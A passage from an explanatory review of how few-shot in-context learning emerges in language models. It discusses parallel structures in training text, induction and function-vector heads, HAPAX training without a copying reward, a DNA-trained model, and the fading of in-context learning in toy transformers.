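These three models lost 52%, 37% and 38% of their above-chance accuracy, so the smallest model must have lost much more than the average. Random replacements did not harm the larger models, and two of them improved.

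Removing parallel structures from the training text damaged the models' ability to learn from the prompt, but not their ability to learn through weight updates. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, models trained on text without parallel structures did about as well as those trained on randomly altered text. For the largest model, the scores were 62.4% and 62.1%, respectively.

However, the loss was uneven across tasks. In the largest model, above-chance accuracy fell by 81% on copying and 73% on giving the last token, which are extractive tasks, but by only 25% on verb forms and 23% on turning adjectives into nouns, which are abstractive. So parallel structures matter for both kinds of task, but much of the overall loss comes from extractive tasks, which the copying view already covers.

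### Repetition and distance

A repeated phrase is also a parallel structure, so the result might come from repetition alone. To check, Chen and colleagues left repetitions intact and altered only pairs that did not end in the same two tokens. Accuracy still fell by 38% on average. Accuracy on the copying task fell by 82%, even though the text still contained every detected repetition. The researchers infer that models generalise from one kind of parallel structure to another. The replacements may also have made the models rely less on patterns in general, which would harm copying too.

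They ran a similar test on long-range dependencies, which are tokens that become easier to predict when the model sees the whole window. Replacing those outside parallel structures cut accuracy by 17.5% on average but hardly affected the two largest models. This fits Han and colleagues' finding about longer contexts and is further evidence that the token-loss difference can diverge from few-shot accuracy.

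The two phrases in a detected pair were on average 343 tokens apart, with a median of 292. These distances mostly reflect the 1,024-token windows that Chen and colleagues used, since two positions picked at random in such a window are on average 341 tokens apart, with a median of about 300. They do show that the pairs are not confined to neighbouring sentences. Chen and colleagues suggest that practice over such distances may explain why models still use the early examples in a long prompt.

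### Unlearning is not the same as origin

The biggest problem with this experiment is that it started with a GPT-2 model that could already learn from examples. Suppose a pattern predicts the right token 80% of the time in clean text, and noise then replaces nine out of ten of those tokens. The pattern is now right only 8% of the time, so training teaches the model to stop following it. Random replacements don't have this effect, because most of them fall where there is no strong pattern to contradict.

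Chen and colleagues chose noise because they wanted the models to unlearn what they had learned from parallel structures, and they expected that skipping those tokens in training would leave the ability intact. They could not afford to train models from scratch, and they list this as future work. Their results are good evidence that few-shot learning relies on predicting that patterns in the text will continue. The models plausibly first learned to do this from parallel structures, but the experiment does not show that they did.

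Another difficulty is that the detector is a trained GPT-2 model, so it finds phrases that such a model already treats as similar. An untrained network might not treat "2015" and "2013" as similar, in which case it couldn't have first learned from this pair how to use examples. Scoring the same text with checkpoints from different points in training could test this. If early checkpoints found mostly repetitions and later ones found looser templates, that would fit the order in which copying and few-shot accuracy appear in Pythia.

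The models were also small and the tasks simple. The researchers avoided harder tasks because GPT-2 fails at most of them, so their results don't cover the more demanding tasks that larger models learn from a prompt.

### Changing the text during pretraining

Later experiments have tested related ideas by changing the data used earlier in training. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. They estimated which windows of text contributed most to the formation of induction heads, then blocked the training signal from up to 10% of the windows or repeated them. The most influential windows contained highly repetitive text, including LaTeX, XML and meaningless strings. Blocking them delayed the formation of the heads and reduced the token-loss difference, while repeating them had the opposite effect. Doing the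 same to random windows made little difference.

The models still all reached similar induction scores eventually. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers blocked 95% of the windows during the critical period. The signal for copying seems to be spread so widely through the text that removing the richest sources only slows their development. If the same is true of parallel structures, removing the top 20% from the start might delay few-shot learning without preventing it. We can't tell from this experiment, which targeted copying and did not measure few-shot accuracy.

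Yang and colleagues tested whether natural passages that define a term and then use it teach a model to apply definitions. They continued training SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a billion tokens that included such passages. On their test with invented word endings, the model still copied from the most similar demonstration. They then replaced 3% of ordinary training text with artificial documents containing definitions of endings and prompts to supply them. Within 50 million tokens, the model had almost stopped favoring the copied form, and it wrote the correct form 56% of the time.

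This is a reason not to assume that a model learns a skill just because its training text contains examples of it. In a natural passage, a reader can often guess the next word without going back to the definition, so training puts little pressure on the model to use it. In the artificial documents, the next word can't be predicted without the definition. But those documents also have the same format as the test, and definitions are not quite the same as parallel structures. The result therefore limits the view more than it contradicts it.

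### Why reusable operations should be enough

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, start with a mathematical description of text and work out when a model trained on it should learn from examples.

One assumption behind this view is that writers build text from reusable operations, such as "name the capital of", that apply to many objects. A sentence can also repeat an operation without restating it, as in "Anna plays the cello, Ben the flute and Carla the drums". After its first clause, this sentence is close to a few-shot prompt.

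In their model, a grammar combines operations into a tree. The tree's description length, $D$, is its number of nodes, and its probability is at least $e^{-\rho D}$, where $\rho$ is a constant. The quantity $R_n$ measures how much longer the description becomes when the text applies an operation to $n$ objects instead of one.

Now give an ideal predictor a series of inputs with their outputs under some function $\phi$, and ask it for each output in turn. Hahn and Goyal prove that the expected total number of mistakes over all $n$ answers is at most proportional to

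$$R_n + D(\phi)$$

The predictor can explain the prompt in two ways. The prompt could be a random string, in which case every new pair is another coincidence, or it could be one operation repeated, which needs only a single description however long the prompt gets. Leaving some constants aside, the second explanation starts with a probability of at least $e^{-\rho(R_n + D)}$. The predictor's total loss can therefore exceed that of a predictor that knew the task from the start by at most $\rho(R_n + D)$ nats. Each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 nats to its loss, because the predictor gave the right answer a probability of at most one half. With $\rho = 2$, $R_n = 1$ and $D = 2$, the limit is 6/0.69, or about 8.7, so the predictor makes at most eight mistakes regardless of how many examples the prompt contains.

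The theorem assumes that the predictor matches the distribution of the training text perfectly, which in effect requires unlimited data and capacity. It also assumes that every possible string, however strange, has a nonzero probability, that the grammar can express the task, and that the inputs come from a finite set of objects. Most importantly, it assumes that repetition adds little complexity, so that $R_n$ is small. In a plain context-free grammar, which generates the parts of a sentence independently, $R_n$ is infinite for more than one object, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

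This account goes further than Xie and colleagues', in which the model picks from a fixed list of hidden topics. Here the model can infer a task that no document contained, as long as the task combines familiar operations. Hahn and Goyal note that this is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding that combining two corpora sometimes produced in-context learning when neither did so alone.

### A small world without few-shot prompts

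To test whether real transformers behave like the ideal predictor, Hahn and Goyal invented a world with 30 objects and 10 functions that map one object to another. They generated four kinds of training text about this world, with 500 million tokens of each, and trained models with up to 85 million weights from scratch.

The first kind of training data consisted of few-shot prompts for single functions. Models trained on it could apply a function in context but couldn't do any of the other tasks, such as working backwards from output to input or deciding which of two functions connects a pair. The second kind followed Xie and colleagues' method with five hidden Markov models, and produced no in-context learning on these tests. A more varied version, with a new generator for each document, helped with some of the tasks.

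For the fourth kind, short random programs generated the documents. A program could loop over ten objects, introduce a new object related to an earlier one, print an object, or choose between two actions. Models trained on these documents scored above chance on every group of tasks and were nearly perfect on the simplest. Removing either the loops or the ability to introduce related objects eliminated in-context learning, while removing the choices made no noticeable difference.

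They also ruled out the possibility that the programs had generated few-shot prompts by accident. Fewer than 0.02% of documents contained a string that looked like a test prompt with at least four examples. When they removed all of these documents and retrained the models, the scores were similar. So a model can acquire few-shot learning without seeing few-shot prompts, a question the Omniglot experiments left open.

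Two of the ten functions never appeared in the same document. Models could usually still combine them in a task, but even the largest could not apply one after the other in a single step. They succeeded when the examples in the prompt also gave the intermediate result. The theory predicts this advantage, because the model can then infer each function separately.

In a model with 21 million weights, one attention head in the top layer attended to earlier tokens that had played the same role as the next token. In a list of countries and capitals, for instance, such a head would attend to the previous capitals when the next token was a capital. This resembles the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues attribute to induction heads in large models. When Hahn and Goyal forced the heads in that layer to attend only to such positions, the model's predictions improved.

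The experiment's main weakness is that its documents are far more repetitive than natural language. Every loop produces ten examples in a row, and the window holds only 64 tokens. Hahn and Goyal acknowledge that natural language repeats most of its structure across documents, in its vocabulary and grammar, whereas their programs repeat it within one document. The experiment shows that recurring templates can produce broad in-context learning from scratch. It doesn't show whether the weaker and messier templates of web text are enough, and Chen and colleagues' experiment, which does use real text, leaves that question open too.

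### A model that has read only DNA

Both accounts describe features of human language, so in-context learning might depend on it. Breslow and colleagues tested this in their genomic study by comparing Evo2, the model trained mainly on DNA, with Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba.

They wrote 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits. Thirty were basic operations, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit, and the rest combined two of these. For Evo2, they represented 0 and 1 by two random DNA letters and separated the examples with a third. If A stands for 0, C for 1 and G for the separator, a prompt with two examples of flipping every bit looks like this:

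```
ACACCCAACACAAACCGCCAAAACAAACCCCACGAAACACCC
```

The first eight letters are an input, and the next eight are its output. The correct continuation after the final input, AAACACCC, is CCCACAAA. Qwen3 received the same problems written in random digits. The letters and digits changed from trial to trial, so a model could not rely on a fixed code.

| Model | Trained on | 1 example | 16 examples | 128 examples |
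|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo2, 1 billion weights | DNA | 13.1% | 22.0% | 30.8% |
| Evo2, 7 billion | DNA | 14.5% | 25.2% | 41.0% |
| Evo2, 40 billion | DNA | 15.0% | 26.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Text | 13.4% | 16.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | Text | 14.0% | 22.9% | 33.8% |

The models' accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples. The starting scores are less impressive than they look, because about a quarter of the correct answers were all zeros or all ones. But always guessing the most common output did not become more accurate with more examples, so the models must have learned something about how the output depends on the input.

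The table doesn't show that Evo2 is better at in-context learning than Qwen3, because long runs of a few symbols are normal in DNA and rare in text. Qwen3 scored only 12.5% on returning the input unchanged, but had no trouble with that task when the prompt had arrows and line breaks.

Breslow and colleagues also tested whether the version of Evo2 with 7 billion weights could tell if a stretch of human DNA was a promoter, a region where a cell starts to read a gene. Accuracy rose from 48.2% with one example to 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the labels of the 16 examples lowered accuracy to 50.2%, so the model was using the pairing of sequences and labels, not just the additional DNA.

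These results rule out the claim that in-context learning requires human language, but they are compatible with explanations based on parallel structures or burstiness. Neither the definition of parallel structures nor the score used to detect them is specific to words. DNA is full of repeated and slightly altered sequences, and one copy may well help a model predict another. Researchers could test this by running the detector on DNA, disrupting the pairs it finds, and training a genomic model on the result.

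A more general view is that almost any varied sequence data can produce in-context learning. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that learning to predict sequences makes adaptation to context inevitable, especially when each sequence has consistent features of its own, such as a document's topic. They also argue that how well a model does on a task in context depends mathematically on the collection of tasks in its training data. On this account, the structure of the text determines what a model can learn from a prompt, not whether it learns from prompts.

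Results from artificial data suggest that the kind of structure matters. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a model trained on short generated programs and no natural data. It learned in context to recall associations, reverse strings and compute sums. Models trained on text from a random context-free grammar could not learn all of the same tasks. Hahn and Goyal's theorem would lead us to expect this, since such a grammar has no simple way to apply one operation to many objects.

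## Does few-shot ability depend on copying circuits?

The copying circuit forms early in training, but few-shot accuracy keeps rising long afterwards. Researchers disagree about how the two are connected. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads, including looser ones that match similar tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large models. Others think that induction heads explain little beyond copying, and that different heads are mostly responsible for few-shot performance.

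Testing whether few-shot ability depends on copying requires separating the tasks that copying helps with from those it doesn't. The extractive prompt "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" already contains its answer, "pen", while the abstractive prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" requires the model to produce "Cairo" itself. If few-shot ability in general depends on induction heads, removing them should hurt performance on both kinds of task. If induction heads only copy, removing them should mostly hurt performance on extractive tasks.

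### Heads that carry the task

Function-vector heads are the main alternative to induction heads as an explanation for few-shot ability. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a small set of attention heads that appear to carry information about which task the demonstrations show. The sum of these heads' average outputs on prompts for one task is called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal state can make the model perform the task without useful demonstrations.

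To find these heads, researchers start by spoiling a prompt. They shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations, so "hot: cold, tall: short, wet: dry, fast:" might become "hot: dry, tall: cold, wet: short, fast:". The model can no longer see that the task is to give antonyms. The researchers then run the model on the spoiled prompt $\tilde p$, but replace the output of one head $a$ with its average output on intact antonym prompts, $\bar a$. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

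$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

If the probability of "slow" rises from 5% to 20%, the score on this prompt is 0.15. The researchers average the score over many prompts and tasks. Since nothing else in the run has changed, a high average means that the head's output carries information about the task to the rest of the network.

### Removing heads from trained models

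Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and one Llama 2. In each model, they took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. Function-vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

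A head's function-vector score and prefix-matching score are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher prefix-matching score than 90 to 95% of all heads. Removing the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove function-vector heads, which encode the task.

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with an average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. When they repeated the test while protecting the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function-vector heads while protecting the top induction heads still reduced accuracy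 a lot. The gap between the two types grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

This comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers select them by their effect on few-shot answers but select induction heads by where those heads attend on random tokens. Testing on separate tasks doesn't remove that difference. Heads chosen for helping with few-shot tasks can be expected to matter for such tasks, so the more informative result is that induction heads which don't also encode the task hardly matter in the larger models.

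Crosbie and Shutova (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They tested two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, on tasks with invented labels. In one task, the model has to label a sequence like "X H X H" as "Foo" because it repeats two letters, and "Z E W F" as "Bar" because it doesn't. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The table shows Llama's accuracy with ten demonstrations, where guessing gives 50%.

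| Task | Full model | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Matching blocked in those heads | 3% of heads removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (such as V D D D) | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Word categories | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

The fourth column shows the results when Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens. This caused most of the drop in accuracy seen when the heads were removed, which suggests that the heads are useful because of this matching. On more ordinary language tasks, removing the induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy to near the accuracy without examples.

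The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from removal and may have removed some. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly explains the large effect of removing induction heads partly by noting that some of them rank highly among the heads that recognise the task. Blocking the matching pattern doesn't rule out this overlap. At the last colon of a prompt, the pattern directs attention to the demonstration labels, because they followed similar tokens, and a head that recognises the task from those labels would have to attend to them too.

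The tasks also differ. "Foo" and "Bar" are both in the prompt, so the model can copy the answer once it has found a similar demonstration. The word-category task requires a loose match because Crosbie and Shutova made sure that no demonstration shared a word with the query. Their results therefore support the idea that induction heads can match by meaning, but don't show that the heads can produce an answer that isn't in the prompt.

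### Heads that start out by copying

Induction heads could still matter for abstractive tasks if the model needs them earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints each. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000, while function-vector scores began a long, gradual rise around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high prefix-matching scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

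Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may be a stepping stone, since a head that already finds relevant earlier tokens may be a good starting point for one that works out the task. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs at once, and their prefix-matching scores may fall because they divide their attention among more uses. But removing function-vector heads with low prefix-matching scores still does considerable harm, which is hard to explain if the heads are doing both jobs. The stepping-stone explanation is also incomplete, because some function-vector heads never had high prefix-matching scores.

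Neither idea fully explains the timing. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time the induction heads appeared, well before the function-vector scores began to rise. Part of the early gain may come from tasks where copying helps.

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing a head from a finished model only shows whether the model needs it at that checkpoint. To find out whether the ability could have developed without that head, researchers have to change the training.

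### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model that gained nothing from learning to copy. They call their method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss skips every token that completes a repeated pair. Take this sentence again, with each word as one token:

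```
Ingrid Halvorsen spoke first , then Ingrid Halvorsen sat down
```

The second "Halvorsen" doesn't count, because "Ingrid Halvorsen" has already appeared and an induction head could predict it. The second "Ingrid" does count, because the pair "then Ingrid" is new. If $U$ is the set of positions that complete a new pair, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log P_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

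The model can still see the skipped tokens when it predicts later ones.

Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion weights each, one normally and one with HAPAX. Both used Pythia's settings and the same 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX skipped 31.7%. To test copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and had it predict the 25th. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower, in relative terms, than the ordinary model's.

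Computing the loss on fewer tokens can't explain this drop. The researchers trained a control model for 5,000 steps and left the same number of tokens out of the loss, but chose them at random. That model scored 93.5% on the copying test, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training and 13.3% for HAPAX at the same step.

They had tried more direct methods first. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. When they kept resetting the weights of any head with a high prefix-matching score, a smaller model developed three times as many induction heads as usual. Models seem to learn to copy one way or another as long as copying helps them predict the text.

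The HAPAX model did worse than the ordinary model on almost every extractive task where the two clearly differed. It correctly chose the first of three listed words 19.1% of the time, against 94.9% for the ordinary model. On 34 abstractive tasks with five demonstrations each, however, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%.

### Taking the answer out of the demonstrations

Copying can help even on an abstractive task if there are few possible answers. One of the 34 tasks is to name the instrument a musician plays, and the test data include only four instruments. With five demonstrations, the right one will often appear in the prompt by chance. The ordinary model scored 23.9%, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common instruments.

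To control for this, Şahin and colleagues ran a second version of the test called target exclusion, in which no demonstration has the same answer as the query. If the answer is "guitar", all five demonstrations show people who play other instruments. The ordinary model's score on the instrument task fell to zero. The table gives the average accuracy for each group of tasks.

| Tasks | Ordinary model, standard test | HAPAX, standard test | Ordinary model, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
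|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

In the standard test, HAPAX did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the models differed significantly. With the target excluded, it did better on 26 of 28 such tasks.

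The second result probably overstates HAPAX's ability. After a repeated word, its loss counts the next token only if that token hasn't followed the word before, so copying the earlier continuation is always wrong at these positions. HAPAX therefore trains the model to avoid copying as well as removing the reward for it, which helps under target exclusion.

For example, when the task is to classify a review as positive or negative, the correct answer is "positive", and the target is excluded, all five demonstrations are labeled "negative". A model that avoids whatever followed the earlier colons is left with "positive" as the obvious alternative. In a larger pair of models with 2.8 billion weights, HAPAX scored 28.8% on this task in the standard test and 86.7% with the target excluded. Less informative demonstrations wouldn't raise the score that much if the model were relying on an understanding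 of sentiment.

Better evidence comes from tasks with so many possible answers that ruling out copied ones barely changes the scores. The smaller HAPAX model put verbs into the past tense with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model, and formed plurals with 76.6% accuracy, compared with 63.9%. It therefore kept its few-shot ability on these tasks despite a severe loss of copying. Avoiding copied answers may have helped here too, but that alone can't produce the correct word.

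Abstractive ability also appeared at about the same time in the ordinary and HAPAX models. In two further training runs with different random starting points, both stayed below 3% on abstractive tasks with the target excluded until about step 3,000, then improved together. By then, the ordinary models had already gone through the usual jump in copying, but the HAPAX models had not. If abstractive learning required that jump, it should at least have been delayed in the HAPAX models.

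### A stricter version

Skipping exact repeats still leaves some reward for copying. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but the model represents them in nearly the same way. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter version, Thresholded-HAPAX, which also skips a token if it and the one before it both resemble those in an earlier pair. They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity of the tokens' representations, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. They set the threshold at 0.3, well below the 0.84 between the two forms of "National". Thresholded-HAPAX removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss.

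The stricter model's accuracy on random repetition was 89% below the ordinary model's. Its average accuracy on abstractive tasks also fell, to 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% with the target excluded. But it translated better than either of the other models, averaging 7.9%, and named capital cities about as well as the ordinary model.

These results are harder to interpret because a threshold this low removes many tokens that a model couldn't predict by copying. Şahin and colleagues call the experiment a stress test. It shows that some abstractive ability can develop with very little copying, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from near-copying. For example, performance on plurals fell from 63.9% in the ordinary model to 23.4%, which could be due to the loss of loose matching or the loss of useful training.

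### What the token-loss difference measures

The two measures of in-context learning also diverge under HAPAX. In one of the extra runs, the ordinary model's token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then stayed at about 0.42. The HAPAX model's difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, so the model predicted later tokens worse than earlier ones. At the same time, it was learning abstractive tasks.

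Copying alone could produce the usual jump in the token-loss difference. Suppose 5% of tokens at position 50 complete a repeated pair, compared with 30% at position 500. If copying lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 1.6 nats, it lowers the average loss by 0.08 nats at position 50 and by 0.48 nats at position 500, so the difference rises by 0.4 nats.

Şahin and colleagues tested this by recalculating the token-loss difference only for text in which neither token was predictable by copying. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and its curve was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to come mainly from the model learning to copy. Consistent with this, Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing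 function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

This weakens a claim in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. Chen and colleagues describe their experiments with repetitive text as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but they measured in-context learning with a version of the token-loss difference. HAPAX can lower such a measure without lowering abstractive accuracy, so we can't tell from these experiments whether induction heads help with abstractive few-shot prompts.

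### Adding practice at copying

If copying circuits limit few-shot ability, extra training on copying should help. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. They put short artificial snippets in front of half of the natural training texts at first, then steadily reduced that share to zero. In some runs, each snippet was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. In others, the repeated tokens were in reverse order, or the order varied at random between forward and reverse. All models of a given size used the same amount of training compute.

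On 14 standard few-shot benchmarks, the practice made almost no difference. At a billion weights, the best model trained with snippets averaged 24.3% and the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2%. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the results were similar at the two smaller model sizes, but at a billion weights the model trained only on natural text did clearly better.

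In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers. Among the billion-weight models, the one trained on natural text had stronger early peaks and more heads with positive copying scores. The snippets didn't clearly produce stronger induction heads at this size, so the largest models don't really test the effect of having them. The smaller models are better evidence that a stronger copying signal doesn't necessarily improve few-shot accuracy.

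Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, always removing at least one. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With forward copying: induction heads removed | With forward copying: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
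| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on natural text depended more on their strongest induction heads than the models given extra practice did, even where that practice had made such heads appear earlier. Sabry and Belz suggest that the practice may have created several interchangeable copying heads, so that losing a few mattered less. Removing random heads from the smallest model produced a 17% gain, which suggests that these figures are noisy. The researchers also did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, and several of the tasks are extractive, so the losses don't show that induction heads solve abstractive tasks.

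The snippets also replaced some natural text, which raised the billion-weight model's perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model equally uncertain) from 14.1 to 14.9. Somewhat weaker language modelling may therefore have offset any benefit from copying. Random strings are also unlike the meaningful repetition in real documents, so practice with more realistic repetition might work better.

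### Replies in defence of copying

HAPAX did not eliminate induction heads. One head out of 128 still had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. But six of the ten heads with the highest scores did not behave like induction heads. They lowered the probability of the token that an induction head would copy, as did two of the top ten in the ordinary model. This weakens the argument that a little matching is enough for few-shot ability.

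Some of the remaining matching may not come from any pressure to copy. A model needs previous-token heads for other purposes, such as joining the fragments of a word. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a partly trained model's early layer, which contained such a head, into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score in the later, untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but some of the same heads later became strong prefix matchers, so a head's random starting weights may already favour matching.

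The size of the models is a more serious limitation. With a billion weights and 41.7 billion tokens of training, even the ordinary model gave the right antonym less than 1% of the time. We can't use HAPAX to learn how the ability to do harder tasks develops, because neither model could do them. The results from the larger pair of models show no sign that copying becomes more important with size. With 2.8 billion weights, HAPAX averaged 25.2% in the standard test and the ordinary model averaged 23.0%. Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered less in larger models.

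Early copying might also help function-vector heads to form, even if they can form without it. Function-vector heads did develop in the HAPAX model, and removing them hurt its abstractive accuracy more than removing heads with high prefix-matching scores did. The usual burst of induction heads is therefore not strictly necessary, at least at this size, though ordinary models may still take that route because it is available. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but did less harm to the HAPAX model, which suggests that the routes differ. To test directly whether early copying helps function-vector heads to form, researchers could trace each one in a HAPAX model back through training and see whether it ever matched prefixes.

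### Copying words and copying meanings

Part of the disagreement comes from how broadly researchers define an induction head. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or other units of meaning instead of single tokens. Models rely on these concept-level heads for tasks such as translating individual words, but they need token-level heads to copy nonsense. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

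Concept-level heads do something like the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues had in mind, and they developed about as strongly under HAPAX as in ordinary training. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that abstractive learning grows out of literal copying, but much weaker evidence against the broader idea that models answer by finding something similar earlier in the prompt. That idea is also harder to test, because almost any use of demonstrations involves finding relevant ones.

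Evidence still supports the narrower account for sequences without meaning. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did much worse than it had with them. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

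HAPAX also narrows down which parts of ordinary text could teach abstractive tasks. Its loss skips a repeated "Ingrid Halvorsen" but still counts "in 2013" after an earlier "in 2015", because the pair is new. The model can therefore still practice on parallel structures like this one. Researchers could test whether abstractive ability comes from these structures by using the same method to train a model from scratch, with a loss that skips the tokens completing them, and checking whether it still learns to form plurals from five examples.

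## Why in-context learning fades in toy models

Stephanie Chan and colleagues stopped training in their 2022 experiments with handwritten characters after about 500,000 steps, when in-context learning was still improving. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked and then slowly declined, a pattern they call transience, while accuracy on the in-weights test gradually rose. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the change.

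Some of the 2022 networks had also lost in-context learning, but some of their training sequences lacked the query character. Matching can't solve those, so a shift to memory is unsurprising. In the longer runs, every sequence was bursty, so the networks could have answered every training question by matching.

The network also never ran out of new sequences. At 32 per step, it trained on at most 1.6 billion of the roughly $10^{27}$ possible sequences. But each of the 1,600 characters was the query about a million times, always with the same label.

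### What changes the speed of the decline

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data to see what would make the ability last.

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About as fast |
| Wider layers | Higher | Slower |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| 20 drawings per character instead of 10 | Higher | Faster |
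| 160 drawings per character instead of 20 | Lower | Faster |
| Zipfian frequencies, exponent 1 | Much later | Slow |
| Zipfian frequencies, exponent 2 | Never appeared | None to measure |

Adding characters helped in-context learning more than adding drawings of each character. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each, probably because each character appeared less often. This explanation also fits the result for an exponent of 1, where many characters are rare.

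Wider layers could help in-context learning last either by improving it directly or by leaving more room for both it and memorising. To find out which, the researchers trained networks on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Extra width consistently improved memorising but not in-context learning, so they concluded that width helps by reducing competition for space.

They also replaced the drawings with the vectors that LLaMa language models use to represent tokens, grouped into 3,200 classes of five similar tokens each. With some starting weights, the networks never developed in-context learning on these data. When it did appear, it faded sooner than with the drawings. The networks still saw lists of labelled examples, so the experiment tested different items but not text.

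The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A moderate penalty stopped the decline for as long as the experiments ran, but the networks memorised almost nothing. A stronger penalty brought the decline back. Penalising only the feed-forward networks or only the image encoder also helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not. This suggests that memorising needs larger weights than matching, and that much of what the networks memorise is stored outside the attention layers.

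Singh and colleagues suspect that memory replaces matching, even though matching already gives the right answer, because attention is too soft. An attention head always leaves a little weight on the wrong items, so the probability of the correct label never quite reaches one, and training keeps rewarding any strategy that raises it further. They had not tested this explanation.

### A strategy that needs the label but ignores the pairing

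Two years later, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the decline in a network small enough to analyze in detail. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward networks. The data contained 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each. Every sequence showed two labelled characters and a query. One of the labelled characters was the same as the query, usually in a different drawing.

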